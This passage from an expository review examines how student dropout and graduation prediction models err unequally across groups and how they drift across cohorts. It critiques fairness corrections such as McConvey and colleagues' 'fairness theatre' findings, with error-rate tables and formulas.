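The models used 27 predictors, such as family background, test scores, grades and the characteristics of the high school. Some were first-year college grades, so a college could run such a model only after a student's first year. The researchers tried four methods, including logistic regression and random forests, and repeated each test on 30 random splits of the data. About 77% of predictions were correct, with no significant difference between methods. The main results leave out students with missing answers,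 which may exclude many of the students whose outcomes are hardest to predict.

The random forest produced these error rates. The last column follows from the other three.

| Group | Earned a degree | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 73% | 6% | 73% | 37% |
| White | 72% | 12% | 65% | 47% |
| Hispanic | 63% | 21% | 28% | 34% |
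| Black | 56% | 19% | 33% | 26% |

The model wrongly predicted failure for Hispanic graduates almost twice as often as for White graduates. It also failed to identify about two-thirds of the White students who did not graduate, compared with a third of the Black students who did not. *Using AI to predict student success in higher education* (Gándara and Anahideh, 2025), a summary for the Brookings Institution, gives some rates that differ from these by a few points but show the same pattern.

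By the rates in the table, the random forest was right about three-quarters of the time in every group, and slightly less often for White students than for the others. Gándara and colleagues nevertheless describe the models as less accurate for Black and Hispanic students. The groups differ mainly in the type of mistake. The model more often wrongly predicts that Black and Hispanic students will not graduate, and more often wrongly predicts that White and Asian students will.

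Gándara and Anahideh suggest several causes. Past gaps in graduation may lead a model to generalise from a group's average and overlook differences within the group. College entrance exams predict performance better for White and Asian students. The data rarely include factors that may matter especially to minoritized students, such as campus climate or family support. The last two points fit the explanation from Virginia, as does an earlier study, reviewed by Gándara and colleagues, that compared several sources of college data. In that study, every source except clicks on course websites produced more false alarms for at least one group of minoritized students.

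#### What the corrections changed

The researchers also tried four ways of reducing the gaps. Two change the data before training:

- Reweighting gives more influence to students from disadvantaged groups who succeeded. It made little difference to the random forest, which suggests that a shortage of such students in the data was not the main problem.
- The "disparate impact remover" alters other predictors, such as native language and family composition, so that they reveal less about race. It reduced the gaps for all the disadvantaged groups, most of all for Black students, but only partly reduced the model's optimism about Asian students.

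The other two build a fairness condition into the training:

- Exponentiated gradient reduction retrains the model repeatedly with new weights on the training records, moving it closer to the condition each time. It did best overall and narrowed the gaps on all four fairness measures, though it helped Hispanic students more than Black students.
- The "meta fair classifier" narrowed the gaps in error rates but not in the share of students predicted to graduate, and its results varied more from one split of the data to the next.

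None of the methods removed the gaps completely. Most lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. The meta fair classifier instead raised it by 10 to 17 points, which is surprising because a fairness condition restricts what a model can do and usually makes it somewhat less accurate. It would be wise to replicate the gain on other data before relying on it.

Gándara and Anahideh report that methods applied during training cut the false alarm rate for Hispanic students from 21% to about 2%. They do not give the matching miss rate. A model could reach 2% by predicting that nearly every Hispanic student will graduate, but it would then find few of those who need help.

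All four methods also required two categories of students, so the researchers put White and Asian students in one and everyone else in the other. This grouping hid differences within the categories. For example, some models were harsher on Black students than on Hispanic students.

The students in this survey left high school around 2004, and colleges have since changed how they admit, fund and advise students. A college also normally trains a model on its own students instead of a national sample. The error rates are therefore a poor guide to how any current system performs, although the link between graduation rates and the direction of the errors is likely to persist.

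### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Gándara and colleagues conclude that models underestimate Black students' chances, but Bird and colleagues conclude that their models overestimate them. These conclusions imply that different students would miss out if a college used a model to decide who gets help. Gándara and Anahideh warn that the college may spend money on minoritized students who would have graduated anyway while overlooking White and Asian students who are struggling. Bird and colleagues warn that Black students close to the threshold will lose places to White students at lower risk.

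The two studies' results differ much less than their conclusions. In both, Black students who succeed are wrongly flagged more often than White students who succeed, and the models miss a smaller share of Black students who do not succeed than of White students who do not. Flags on Black students are also wrong less often than flags on White students. Bird and colleagues say they would have reached the same conclusion as earlier researchers if they had looked only at false alarm rates.

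Gándara and colleagues compared students who had the same outcome, while Bird and colleagues compared students with similar scores. As in the two-group example, a group with a lower graduation rate will usually have more false alarms even if the scores are equally reliable for both groups. The error rates from the 2002 cohort therefore do not show whether Black and White students with the same score were equally likely to graduate. Gándara and colleagues did not test calibration, so it is unknown whether the gap found in Virginia exists in the national data.

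The Virginia comparison is more useful for a college with a fixed number of tutoring places, because the last place should go to whichever remaining student is most likely to fail. False alarm rates matter more where a low score can hurt a student. Gándara and colleagues worry about colleges that use predictions to refuse admission or to steer minoritized students into courses that seem easier. Both uses take opportunities away from students who are wrongly predicted to fail.

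Among students with the highest scores in the Virginia degree model, Black students graduated less often than White students with similar scores. If a college used those scores to award places in an honours programme, this gap would help Black applicants, because the model overestimated their chances of graduating.

No adviser acted on any of these predictions, and no student in the Virginia simulation actually lost tutoring. A test on old records can show which students a college would contact, but not whether tutoring would have helped those left out, or whether a false alarm would have discouraged a student who was doing well. The choice of whom to contact matters only to the extent that the contact affects students.

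### Other countries and other groups

Most audits examine race in the United States. In a chapter for the OECD, Baker describes research on biased algorithms in education as extremely focused on that country. The few audits from elsewhere show similar trade-offs between groups defined by sex, age or nationality.

Karimi-Haghighi, Hernández-Leo and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Early Dropout*, studied computer engineering students at an unnamed university in "a multinational country in Europe". After removing students with missing data, they had 667 who enrolled between 2009 and 2017, of whom 43% dropped out after their first year. They used only what the university knew at enrolment: sex, age, nationality, the type and location of the high school, and the admission grade. They trained a small neural network on the students who enrolled up to 2013 and tested it on 258 who enrolled later,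 where its AUC was 0.77.

They compared the average estimated risk of students who did not drop out, which should be low, rather than counting flags. This measure depends heavily on calibration. Before calibration, the model gave students who stayed an average risk of 19% and those who left only 27%, although 43% of all the students dropped out. After calibration, the averages rose to 42% and 64%, while the AUC stayed the same.

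Among students who stayed, the calibrated model overstated the risk of foreign students more than that of nationals, and the risk of students with low admission grades more than that of students with high ones. Both groups also drop out more often. For example, 58% of foreign students left, compared with 41% of nationals. The results for sex were inconsistent. When the outcome was either dropping out or failing at least four first-year subjects, the uncalibrated model overstated men's risk more, and the calibrated model overstated women's more. Only 9% of the students were women, which would be about 23 people in the test data, so either result may be noise.

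Karimi-Haghighi and colleagues then applied a correction that makes one kind of error equal across groups while keeping the scores calibrated. Kleinberg's proof does not rule this out, because the other kind of error can remain unequal. After the correction, students who stayed enrolled had similar average predicted risks in most pairs of groups. The study had so few students, though, that it is hard to know whether the correction would work as well on the next cohort.

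Larger numbers come from the Ontario college where McConvey and colleagues did their fieldwork. They could not test the commercial system the college uses, so they built a similar model from 168,550 records of students entering between 2008 and 2023. The model uses 46 items available at enrolment to predict whether a student will finish the programme within the allowed time. It had an AUC of 0.86 on 42,138 students held back for testing. The table gives its results after calibration. The first column can be calculated from the other three.

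| Group | Finished in time | Flagged | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 66% | 24% | 8% | 44% |
| International | 84% | 8% | 2% | 56% |
| Men | 69% | 23% | 7% | 41% |
| Women | 78% | 12% | 3% | 56% |
| Under 25 | 70% | 21% | 6% | 43% |
| 25 to 35 | 82% | 9% | 2% | 62% |
| Over 35 | 82% | 9% | 3% | 67% |

In groups where most students finish, the model raises few false alarms but misses most of the students who will struggle. It would have failed to flag two-thirds of the students over 35 who did not finish.

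Calibration made the model miss more of the students who did not finish, and it widened the gap between domestic and international students from 4 points to about 12. Before calibration, the model missed 37% of the domestic students who did not finish and 41% of the international students. Afterwards it missed 44% and 56%. The researchers had added artificial records to the training data to balance successes and failures, which tends to make a model overstate risk. Calibration lowered the risk estimates, so fewer students crossed the threshold.

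The Ontario records also have flaws. The college counts a transfer to another institution as a failure. It also ran early-warning tools and support programmes during these years, and the researchers had no record of who received help.

Fewer audits compare students by income, disability or language, and audits of high school models are scarce in general, as Pan and Zhang point out in *Examining the Algorithmic Fairness in Predicting High School Dropouts*. In *Using Machine Learning to Advance High School Dropout Prediction and Prevention*, Alam predicted which students would leave school in ninth or tenth grade. Most of the models tended to discriminate by English proficiency, disability and economic disadvantage, and complex methods did about as well as logistic regression. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a survey of risks from AI in education, describes an audit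 of three risk models that found bias by sex, first language, parents' education and reading environment at home. Adding records from minority groups or training separate models did not reduce the bias and sometimes increased it. Separate models had a similar effect when used to predict degrees in Virginia.

The same issue arises in online courses over a much shorter period, since some models update a student's risk of quitting after every click. *Fairness of In-session Dropout Prediction* reports that whether such a model looks fair depends on the fairness measure, the student group and the training data.

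Schools and colleges can compare a model's accuracy only across groups that they record well. McConvey and colleagues could not compare students by family background because the Ontario college knew for only 47% of them whether they were the first in their family to attend college. Its records also combine non-binary students, those who declined to state a gender and those with missing data into one category, which had 42 people in the test data. The model wrongly flagged 6 of the 18 who finished. This false alarm rate of 33% is almost five times the rate for men, but it is imprecise because the group is so small.

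## Attempts to make the predictions fairer

When an audit shows unequal errors, a college can change the student data the model uses, how the model is trained, or how staff turn its scores into flags. Researchers have tested all three approaches on past records. The results depend on which error they tried to equalize, and sometimes on details of the code that the people using the flags would never see.

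### Whether to use protected attributes as predictors

Many developers leave out protected attributes, the characteristics such as race, sex or disability on which the law restricts discrimination. The main argument for including them is that the same record can mean different things in different groups. A low English mark in ninth grade is probably a weaker warning sign for a student who arrived in the country last year, and is learning the language quickly, than for a native speaker. A model that cannot tell them apart gives both the same estimate, which is too high for one and too low for the other. In a logistic regression, the builder can add two terms to allow for this:

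score = a + b × mark + c × G + d × (mark × G)

G is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The weight c raises or lowers the estimated risk of the whole group, and d changes how much a mark affects the estimate for its members. Ensembles of decision trees can learn such differences without extra terms if the data include G.

The main argument against using group membership as a predictor is that the model may rely on something a student cannot change. If the model gives group membership a large weight, it will still add the group's extra risk to the prediction for a student who starts attending every day and passing every course.

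In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) tested how much difference including these attributes makes at a large US public university. They used records on 93,457 students on campus and 24,198 in fully online programmes to predict who would not return a year after first enrolling. One version of each model used 58 predictors, including first-term grades. The other left out four of them: sex, first-generation status, high financial need, and membership of an underrepresented minority. The researchers trained the models on earlier cohorts and tested them on students who entered in autumn 2018.

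The model performed almost identically with and without the four attributes. In the online programmes, the miss rate was 32.7% with them and 32.9% without them. On campus, it was 45.9% in both cases. Gaps between groups also did not change significantly. One reason is that the four attributes, used alone, explained almost none of the variation in dropout at this university.

Including the attributes changed the order of the risk list slightly. Among the 6,939 online test students, those with high financial need moved down by 60 places on average, and the others moved up by about 105. Yu and colleagues count this as a small gain in fairness because the group with more dropouts was ranked as less risky than before. That makes sense if a high score is a burden to students, but if a college phones the riskiest students first, the same shift means that students with high financial need are called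 later.

Yu and colleagues prefer to include demographic attributes, partly because leaving them out can be a "colorblind" stance that ignores unequal conditions. In *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues (2023) argue against including them. They accept that a model without race can make a student's suspensions look like a purely personal failing when the school punishes one group more harshly. But they argue that a model with race can also mislead, because staff who see race listed as a risk factor may blame the student's culture instead of the school.

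Baker and colleagues' most practical objection to demographic predictors is that a counsellor can act on a student's absences but not on the student's race. When a demographic attribute and absences are correlated, a model that includes both may give less weight to absences, even though the school could change them. Baker and colleagues cite systems in use where a single demographic variable supplied over a quarter of the model's predictive power. A model that uses demographic variables can also be too optimistic about a student from a wealthy family who is failing courses and often absent.

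Better accuracy can be a sign that a model has learned human bias. In 2013, Wolff and colleagues reported that an unnamed demographic variable improved their predictions of course grades. Baker and colleagues recount that the presenters revealed in the discussion after the talk that the variable was race. Among students with identical assignment grades and participation, those from a disadvantaged group received lower course grades, so the model may have become more accurate by learning the instructors' bias.

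The categories are also crude. In Seattle, nearly 40% of students recorded as Black or African American speak a language other than English at home, so a single weight for the whole group treats students with very different histories alike. Groups with too few students in the data get no useful weight.

Removing an attribute from a model can leave in other variables related to it. Baker and colleagues distinguish a proxy, which predicts the outcome only because it reveals the group, from a mediating variable, which affects the outcome itself. A postal code can be a proxy for race. Absences caused by poverty are a mediating variable, because missing school makes it harder to graduate whether or not a student is poor. Baker and colleagues would keep mediating variables, treat proxies with the same caution as the attributes themselves, and use the attributes only to check the finished model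 for unequal errors.

A college could address much of the objection about counsellors by using an attribute to calculate a score without showing it to staff as a reason for the flag. The objection about biased grades is harder to answer, because it concerns the outcome the model learns to predict. The benefit of including an attribute probably also depends on what else is in the records. The benefit was negligible where the model had a full term of grades, but Virginia's course model, which often had no college grades, became better calibrated when it included race.

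### Changing the data, the training or the output

Besides adding or removing predictors, developers can reduce gaps between student groups by altering the data before training, building a fairness condition into the training, or adjusting the finished model's output.

Reweighing is a common way to alter the data. It gives each past student a weight equal to the share of all students with the same outcome, divided by the share of the student's own group with that outcome:

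weight = P(Y) / P(Y ∣ G)

In the earlier two-group example, 90% of group A and 70% of group B graduate, or 80% overall. A graduate in B gets a weight of 0.80/0.70, or 1.14, and a non-graduate in B gets 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. In A the weights are 0.89 and 2. After weighting, the graduation rate is 80% in each group. If a student's group can be identified from the records, a model trained on the weighted data will tend to understate risk in B and overstate it in A. The groups' false alarm rates move closer together, but calibration gets worse.

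During training, the computer normally looks for the weights that make the prediction error as small as possible. A developer can ask it to minimise a different total:

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

A larger λ puts more emphasis on closing the gap. Methods with a built-in fairness condition narrowed but did not remove the gaps on the records of the 2002 tenth graders.

A college can adjust a model's predictions without changing the model, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group or reversing some predictions near the threshold. This requires only the scores, each student's group and, for some methods, past outcomes. It is often the only option for a college that buys its model from a company.

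### Experiments on two kinds of course

Two studies from 2025 compared corrections on course records. In one, *Unveiling Accuracy-Fairness Trade-Offs*, Opoku, Pei and Xing (2025) used data on 25,690 students at the Open University, a British distance-learning institution, to predict who would pass a course. Their uncorrected logistic regression was right for 75% of students and had an AUC of 0.83. They tried reweighing, removing the protected attribute, and adjusting the other predictors to have the same distribution in every group. They also tried changing the model's output scores to equalize error rates.

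The three changes to the data reduced the gaps by sex, age, disability and local deprivation, and accuracy hardly changed. The correction to the output lowered accuracy and left larger gaps than the other methods for age, deprivation and disability. Exactly how much each method reduced accuracy is hard to tell, because the researchers report a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of passing and failing students predicted correctly) of about 0.78 in the comparison of methods, but their results for the uncorrected model imply about 0.75.

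It is unclear which error Opoku and colleagues meant to equalize. They define the positive result as a pass, so the gap they measured is in false alarm rates. For example, students with disabilities who passed were more likely than other passing students to be predicted to fail. Yet Opoku and colleagues justify the measure as a way to find failing students equally well in every group, which would require equal miss rates. The predictions also use total clicks and the number of assessments completed, apparently over the whole course, which an early-warning model would not have in time.

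In *Balancing Act*, Cheng, Pei and Liu (2025) tested making predictions earlier. They studied 215 students at seven Indiana schools who were taking Advanced Placement statistics, a high school course that can earn college credit. They predicted who would score below 3 out of 5 on the final exam, first from background information alone and then again after each of the first two review assignments.

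Cheng and colleagues recommend predicting after the first assignment because the gaps between racial groups were smallest then. But at that point the models had an average balanced accuracy of only 0.57, compared with 0.50 for guessing, and they missed 68% of the students who went on to score below 3. A model that predicts poorly for every group can easily have small gaps between groups.

The researchers then tried three changes in turn:

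- They copied records of students from underrepresented racial groups until the groups were equal in size. Accuracy rose sharply, but the gap in flag rates grew.
- They adjusted the thresholds. This reduced the gap in flag rates again and cost a little accuracy. The gap in the share of flags that were wrong may have grown, though not significantly.
- They removed race from the predictors. After the first assignment, neither accuracy nor fairness changed significantly, much as Yu and colleagues had found.

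The sharp rise in accuracy may not be real. The researchers seem to have copied the records before dividing them into training and test data. If so, copies of the same student's record could end up in both, and the models could score well by memorizing them. The small test set also weakens the fairness results. Only 11.6% of the students were neither White nor Asian, which would be about six of the 54 in the original test data, so one more mistake would raise an error rate for that group by at least 17 percentage points. The study is useful mainly as a caution that equalizing group sizes does not necessarily equalize errors.

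### Correcting a purchased model in Ontario

McConvey and colleagues published the fullest test of output corrections in September 2026. The Ontario college they studied had bought a platform that chooses and trains models automatically. College staff could see little of how it did this and could not change the algorithm it chose. Vendor contracts generally forbid such changes, so the researchers asked what a college can achieve by adjusting the scores it receives.

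The researchers applied the corrections to the replica described earlier. They treated it as if a vendor owned it, so they used only corrections that did not require inspecting or retraining it. They fitted each correction on one set of students and measured the results on another 42,138 students.

They tested six methods, most of them simplified to work under these restrictions:

- GetFair searches for one new threshold that applies to everybody.
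- Decoupled classifiers convert the original scores into new ones with a separate formula for each group.
- Reject option changes uncertain predictions, where the estimated chance of success is between 40% and 60%. It removes flags in the smallest group and adds them in the others.
- Modification with bias scores reverses predictions that a formula marks as likely to reflect group membership.
- Bias mitigation trains a second model on the college's records to estimate how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group. It then replaces some predictions in the smallest group.
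- Group-balanced conformal prediction sets a threshold for each group so that the same share of every group is flagged. The researchers set that share at half.

The researchers dropped a seventh method because it works with only two groups, and a single comparison of domestic and international students would have taken months to compute.

McConvey and colleagues count predicted success as the positive result, so their "false positive" is a missed student, someone wrongly predicted to succeed, and their "false negative" is a false alarm. The table restates their results for domestic and international students as missed students and false alarms.

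| Correction | Domestic: flagged | Domestic: false alarm rate | Domestic: miss rate | International: flagged | International: false alarm rate | International: miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 8% | 44% | 8% | 2% | 56% |
| GetFair | 21% | 5% | 50% | 8% | 2% | 56% |
| Decoupled classifiers | 24% | 8% | 44% | 8% | 2% | 56% |
| Reject option | 29% | 12% | 38% | 8% | 2% | 58% |
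| Modification with bias scores | 24% | 8% | 44% | 9% | 2% | 55% |
| Bias mitigation | 24% | 8% | 44% | 4% | 1% | 77% |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | 53% | 37% | 16% | 56% | 50% | 9% |

Decoupled classifiers changed no predictions here. GetFair lowered the false alarm rate for domestic students but missed more of those who did not finish.

#### How group size misdirected the corrections

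Bias mitigation raised the miss rate for international students from 56% to 77%. It removed the flags from 706 international students, nearly half of those flagged in that group, and changed no other predictions. About 580 of the 706 (calculated from the published rates) did not finish their programmes, and an adviser using the new list would no longer have seen them.

The cause was a rule in the code that treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but they were already flagged far less often than domestic students. The reject option method used the same rule and also widened the gap in flag rates, from 16 percentage points to 21.

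The code also treated the absence of a flag as the favourable result, and choosing the right group would not fix this second assumption. If a flag brings help, international students were indeed worse off before the correction, because the model missed a larger share of those who did not finish. Both methods then removed flags from international students, who needed more of them.

The researchers reran both methods with a different rule, which treated the group with the most flags as disadvantaged. The reject option method then narrowed the gap in flag rates to 9 points. The miss rate fell from 56% to 46% for international students but rose from 44% to 50% for domestic students. The bias mitigation method's results did not change, because other parts of the code also depended on correcting a minority. McConvey and colleagues do not claim that the second rule is fair. They could not tell whether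 international students' high predicted success came from bias, selective admissions or different support.

#### What "fairness theatre" means

The clearest example of what McConvey and colleagues call "fairness theatre" came when they corrected for gender using a method called modification with bias scores. They required the gender groups' false alarm rates to be within 5 percentage points of each other, and the method achieved this by removing flags from thousands of students.

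| | Women: before | Women: after | Men: before | Men: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12% | 4% | 23% | 9% |
| False alarm rate | 3% | 0.2% | 7% | 0.5% |
| Miss rate | 56% | 84% | 41% | 73% |

About 3,400 more students who did not finish would have gone without a flag, while the number of false alarms would have fallen by about 1,450. A dashboard that tracked only false alarm rates would show near-perfect equality between groups but not the increase in missed students.

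The false alarm rates for women and men were only 3.5 points apart, which already met the requirement. The method was probably responding to the third category, the 42 students whose gender is non-binary or unknown. A noisy estimate for such a small group may have caused the method to remove the flags of thousands of other students.

McConvey and colleagues use the term "theatre" only for corrections that improve measured fairness without reducing the errors students face. Decoupled classifiers changed almost nothing, so they were ineffective, but the term does not apply to them. The term does not imply an intent to deceive, since a college may adopt such a correction in good faith and report the improved figure to its board.

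Group-balanced conformal prediction cut the number of missed students from about 5,200 to 1,600, but it flagged slightly more than half of all students and raised false alarms from about 1,550 to more than 13,000. McConvey and colleagues estimate that, at that rate, a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would have to contact about 100 students per adviser in the first weeks of term. They consider flag rates of 8% to 25% manageable. They took that range from the replica's own flag rates, which they judged to be in line with typical advising capacity. They did not base it on a count of how many students the college's advisers can see.

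The result also depends on flagging half of every group. A target of about 18% would have kept the total number of flags the same and moved some of them from domestic to international students. The study reports results only for the 50% target, so it does not show that equal flag rates are unworkable.

#### How far the results apply

The study shows that a correction can do harm that its fairness measure does not detect. It is weaker evidence that vendor restrictions cause the harm, because the researchers did not run the same corrections with full access to the model. A developer with full access could make the same mistake about group size. Restrictions do make the mistake harder to repair, since they prevent a college from retraining the model or changing the outcome it predicts.

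The error rates come from a replica of one college's system. McConvey and colleagues had no scores or flag rates from the real system to compare with the replica's, and they do not expect the exact figures to hold elsewhere. They also tested simplified versions of several published methods, so a poor result does not necessarily mean the original method performs poorly.

Each correction handled one attribute, so the researchers produced separate sets of predictions for age, gender and residency. The same student could be flagged in one set but not in another, so a college would have to choose which set to give its advisers. The researchers could not correct for race, disability or income, because the data did not include race or disability and had no usable measure of income.

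## What happens when a model meets later cohorts

Schools use a model trained on past students to make predictions about later ones. By then, the students, the records or the link between records and outcomes may have changed. Researchers call this drift, and it can make a well-tested model less accurate for everyone or for one group.

Some studies of accuracy "over time" follow a model through the calendar years after its training, while others compare predictions made early and late in a student's career. Both kinds of study depend on how long it takes to learn a student's outcome, because that delay determines how old the training records must be.

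### Early and late predictions

Predictions usually improve as a student moves through college and the records build up. *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (Glandorf, Lee and colleagues, 2024) covers 33,133 students who entered the University of California, Irvine, between 2011 and 2016. It counts students as dropouts if they had not graduated and took no courses for four terms in a row. A random forest had an AUC of 0.76 after one term, 0.83 after one year and 0.91 after two years.

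The most useful records also changed. At enrolment, they included high school grades and whether the student was still learning English. College grades mattered most after one term, and the number of terms the student had enrolled in mattered most after two years. The definition of dropout probably explains part of this. The university has three terms a year, so a student who left after the first year has missed three terms by the end of the second year and needs to miss only one more to count as a dropout. A model can easily identify these students, but an adviser can do little to help them because they have already left.

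Glandorf and colleagues found that after one year, dropout was about equally predictable in every group, though slightly easier to predict for students from low-income families and underrepresented minorities. High school grades had no predictive value for underrepresented minorities once a year of college records was available. The comparison used AUCs, so false alarm rates could still differ between groups.

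Many colleges still predict at enrolment, when student records contain the least information. McConvey and colleagues report that vendors often deliver scores at that point and require an extra licence for updates during the term. In Virginia, the bias against Black students was also larger among first-time students.

The Irvine test did not separate earlier cohorts from later ones, so it does not show how well a model trained on students from 2011 would have worked on students from 2016.

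### The wait for an outcome

Suppose a district used a model in spring 2026 to estimate which of its eighth graders would not graduate from high school four years later. The most recent class with known outcomes graduated in June 2025.

| School year | Class that supplies the training records | Class that the district scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Eighth grade: the district collects the records | Third grade |
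| 2024–25 | Twelfth grade: outcomes become known in June | Seventh grade |
| 2025–26 | Has left school | Eighth grade: the model estimates risks |
| 2029–30 | Has left school | Twelfth grade: outcomes become known in June |

The model has to learn from students at least five years older, whose eighth-grade records come from a pandemic year. The district cannot fully check the model's predictions until summer 2030. Adding younger classes to the training data would not solve the problem, because the only outcomes known so far in those classes are dropouts.

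The delay also slows the use of new indicators. Education Week's *With So Many Kids Struggling in School* (2022) reports that the pandemic led experts to look beyond attendance, behaviour and coursework. But if a district began surveying eighth graders about their wellbeing in 2021–22, it could not train its graduation model on the answers until that class graduated in 2026.

### Kinds of drift

Let X be a student's records and Y the outcome. The data depend on how common each kind of record is and on how often students with that record have the outcome:

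P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y ∣ X)

A change in who enrols alters P(X), which is called covariate drift. For example, a college that opens an evening programme will enrol more students over 30. If a 35-year-old with given grades is as likely to finish as before, a model that estimated this probability correctly will still be accurate, though it will flag a different number of students. But if the training data included few students over 30, the model may predict their outcomes poorly.

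A change in P(Y ∣ X), known as concept drift, makes the model's risk estimates wrong. This may have happened with attendance since the pandemic. Chronic absence has become more common, and if many of the newly absent students will still graduate, an absence is now a weaker warning sign. The earlier weights gave Ines a risk of 53%. Suppose the correct weight for each percentage point of absence has fallen from 0.08 to 0.05. Her risk is then 43%, but the old model still estimates 53% and flags her.

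What a record means can change even when its name doesn't. If a district gave no failing marks in spring 2020, some students who would normally have failed mathematics have a pass on file. A model trained on earlier students' passes will underestimate their risk. Teachers can cause similar changes by redesigning a course. *Exploring Student Engagement and Outcomes* (Macredie, Shepperd and colleagues, 2022) describes a computer science module in London that changed every year. In its first term, students had to take quizzes to unlock each week's material, so the website recorded how far they had got. The second term had no quizzes, and the same website recorded much less about their progress.

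The overall success rate, P(Y), can also change, which researchers call label drift. *Explainable Learning Analytics* (Tiukhova, Vemuri et al., 2024) gives pass rates for a first-year economics course in Belgium, taught each spring to about 700 students. The pass rate was 46% in 2019, 62% in 2020, during the first lockdown, and 46% again in 2021. A model calibrated on the lockdown year would have overestimated the next year's pass rate by about 16 points, unless the students' records had also changed in a way that lowered its predictions.

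### Why a random split hides drift

Builders often test a model on a random sample of the same records they use for training. Suppose a college predicts course failure only from whether a student missed the first assignment. In 2022 and 2023, 60% of those who missed it failed. In 2024, teachers began to accept late work, and that share fell to 30%.

A random split puts students from all three years into both the training and the test data. If equal numbers missed the assignment each year, the model estimates that these students have a 50% risk of failing. Half of those in the test data do fail, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. If the college instead trains the model on 2022 and 2023 and tests it on 2024, the model predicts that 60% of the students who missed the assignment will fail, but only 30% do.

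Even a split by year can overstate a model's accuracy when outcomes take years to observe. Researchers often train on one class and test on the next, although the first class would not yet have graduated when a school needed predictions for the second. Esbenshade, Vitale and Baker (2024), in *Non-Overlapping Leave Future Out Validation (NOLFO)*, propose testing only on classes whose records date from after the training outcomes were known. Under this rule, a district testing predictions for the eighth graders of 2020–21 could train only on classes that had graduated by June 2020, the last of which was in eighth grade in 2015–16.

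Another approach is to leave out one cohort at a time and train on all the others. Paz (2025) did this in *When Administrative Networks Fail* with 1,343 civil engineering students from 15 cohorts at an Argentine university. The baseline model used records from the first three semesters and had an AUC of 0.98. This shows that the model transfers well to a cohort it has not seen, but most of the tests trained the model partly on later cohorts to predict an earlier one, which a system in actual use cannot do.

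Splitting by cohort does not prevent data leakage either. Paz's first models had perfect scores because two of the variables were recorded after the outcome. A field that staff fill in when a student leaves indicates the outcome in every cohort, so the leak can only be found by checking when each item was recorded.

### How well trained models last

Esbenshade and colleagues ran the longest test, on 3.4 million yearly records of about 740,000 students in 76 US school districts. They trained models on the ninth graders of 2006 and predicted graduation for every ninth-grade class up to 2020.

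| Model | AUC for 2006 students held back from training | AUC for the 2020 class |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Boosted trees | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.78 |

The AUCs ranged from about 0.80 to 0.87 in the years between, with no clear drop during the pandemic. Models trained on three classes did about as well as models trained on one. Esbenshade and colleagues conclude that a provider may be able to use a model for several years without retraining it, which would also let the provider delete old student data.

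Accuracy may be less steady in individual districts than in the national data. In a separate test of four large districts, one district's model lost accuracy rapidly, even within the years that supplied its training data. Wisconsin's statewide model had an AUC of 0.86 in early tests but 0.80 in use. The set of districts in the national data also changed from year to year, ranging from 16 to 62 districts, so a steady AUC does not mean that each district's results were steady.

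The AUC also measures only how well a model ranks students by risk, so it would not show whether the pandemic had made the estimated risks too high or too low. Many of the models' predictors compared students with others in the same year, which keeps the ranking useful when everyone's absences rise.

#### A university where website data aged badly

Kustitskaya, Esin and Noskov (2025), in *Model Drift in Deployed Machine Learning Models for Predicting Learning Success*, tracked models in use at Siberian Federal University, where staff see a traffic-light rating of each student's risk of failing at least one course that semester. One model uses background and academic history, such as age, funding, transfers and earlier grades. It was trained on data from 38,550 students from 2018 to 2021, and its performance fell only slightly by 2024. Two other models, one for autumn and one for spring, also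 use clicks and current marks from the course website and were trained on data from 2022.

In cross-validation on the 2022 data, the website models missed fewer than 1% of the students who failed a course. The miss rate was 26% in spring 2023, 42% in autumn 2023 and 31% in autumn 2024. Kustitskaya and colleagues conclude that the models had overfitted, meaning that they had learned patterns specific to the training data. The data contain weekly records for each student, so a random split could have put one week of a student's records in the training data and the next in the test data, making the test far too easy. Drift is probably not the main reason for the higher miss rates, because it should have made the models do worse in autumn 2024 than in autumn 2023.

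However, half of the items in the website records had shifted moderately or strongly between 2022 and autumn 2024. Instructors design their own course pages, and only 5 of the university's 21 schools had pages for more than half of their courses. Items that measured a student's distance from the class average were more stable than those that compared the student with the top of the class.

To measure these shifts, the researchers sorted each item's values into bins and calculated a population stability index, a measure borrowed from credit scoring:

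PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of students in bin i in the two periods. By convention, a value below 0.1 is negligible. The national rise in chronic absence from 15% to 22% would score only 0.03 with two bins, even though the number of chronically absent students would grow by nearly half. A low index therefore does not mean that a school's number of flags will stay manageable.

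In autumn, the background model's combined accuracy score was 16 to 20% lower for first-year students than for older students. The gap disappeared each spring, once the first-year students had university grades. Their poor autumn predictions came from missing records, and a newer model missing the same records would have the same problem.

#### Before and during the pandemic

Courses change in ordinary years too. Tiukhova and colleagues compared 16 measures of online study in an autumn accountancy course at the same Belgian university. Ten changed significantly between 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic, and 14 between 2019 and 2020. In the spring economics course, 13 changed as the first lockdown began and nine the year after.

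These results show how much students' online behaviour changes, but not how much accuracy a model loses. *Evaluation of early student performance prediction given concept drift* (2025) tested accuracy on data from the pandemic period. A linear regression with two hand-picked items was more accurate than commonly used complex models that used many items. Earlier work on tutoring software, reviewed in *Concept Drift Detection for Knowledge Tracing*, also found that newer methods adapted less well to later data than classic decision trees. In the 76 school districts, however, the random forest kept its accuracy over time better than logistic regression. A builder therefore cannot assume that either a simple or a complex model will stay accurate longer.

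### Gaps between groups in later years

Very few studies track how gaps in accuracy between student groups change from year to year. Esbenshade and colleagues did not compare groups, and they warn that steady overall accuracy may hide a decline for some students.

In theory, drift in one group can make a model's predictions worse for that group alone. Yao, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *When the Past Misleads*, simulated two groups and changed the link between records and outcomes in only one. As they added older training data, the AUC fell for the group that had changed and rose slightly for the other, because the model increasingly fitted the stable group.

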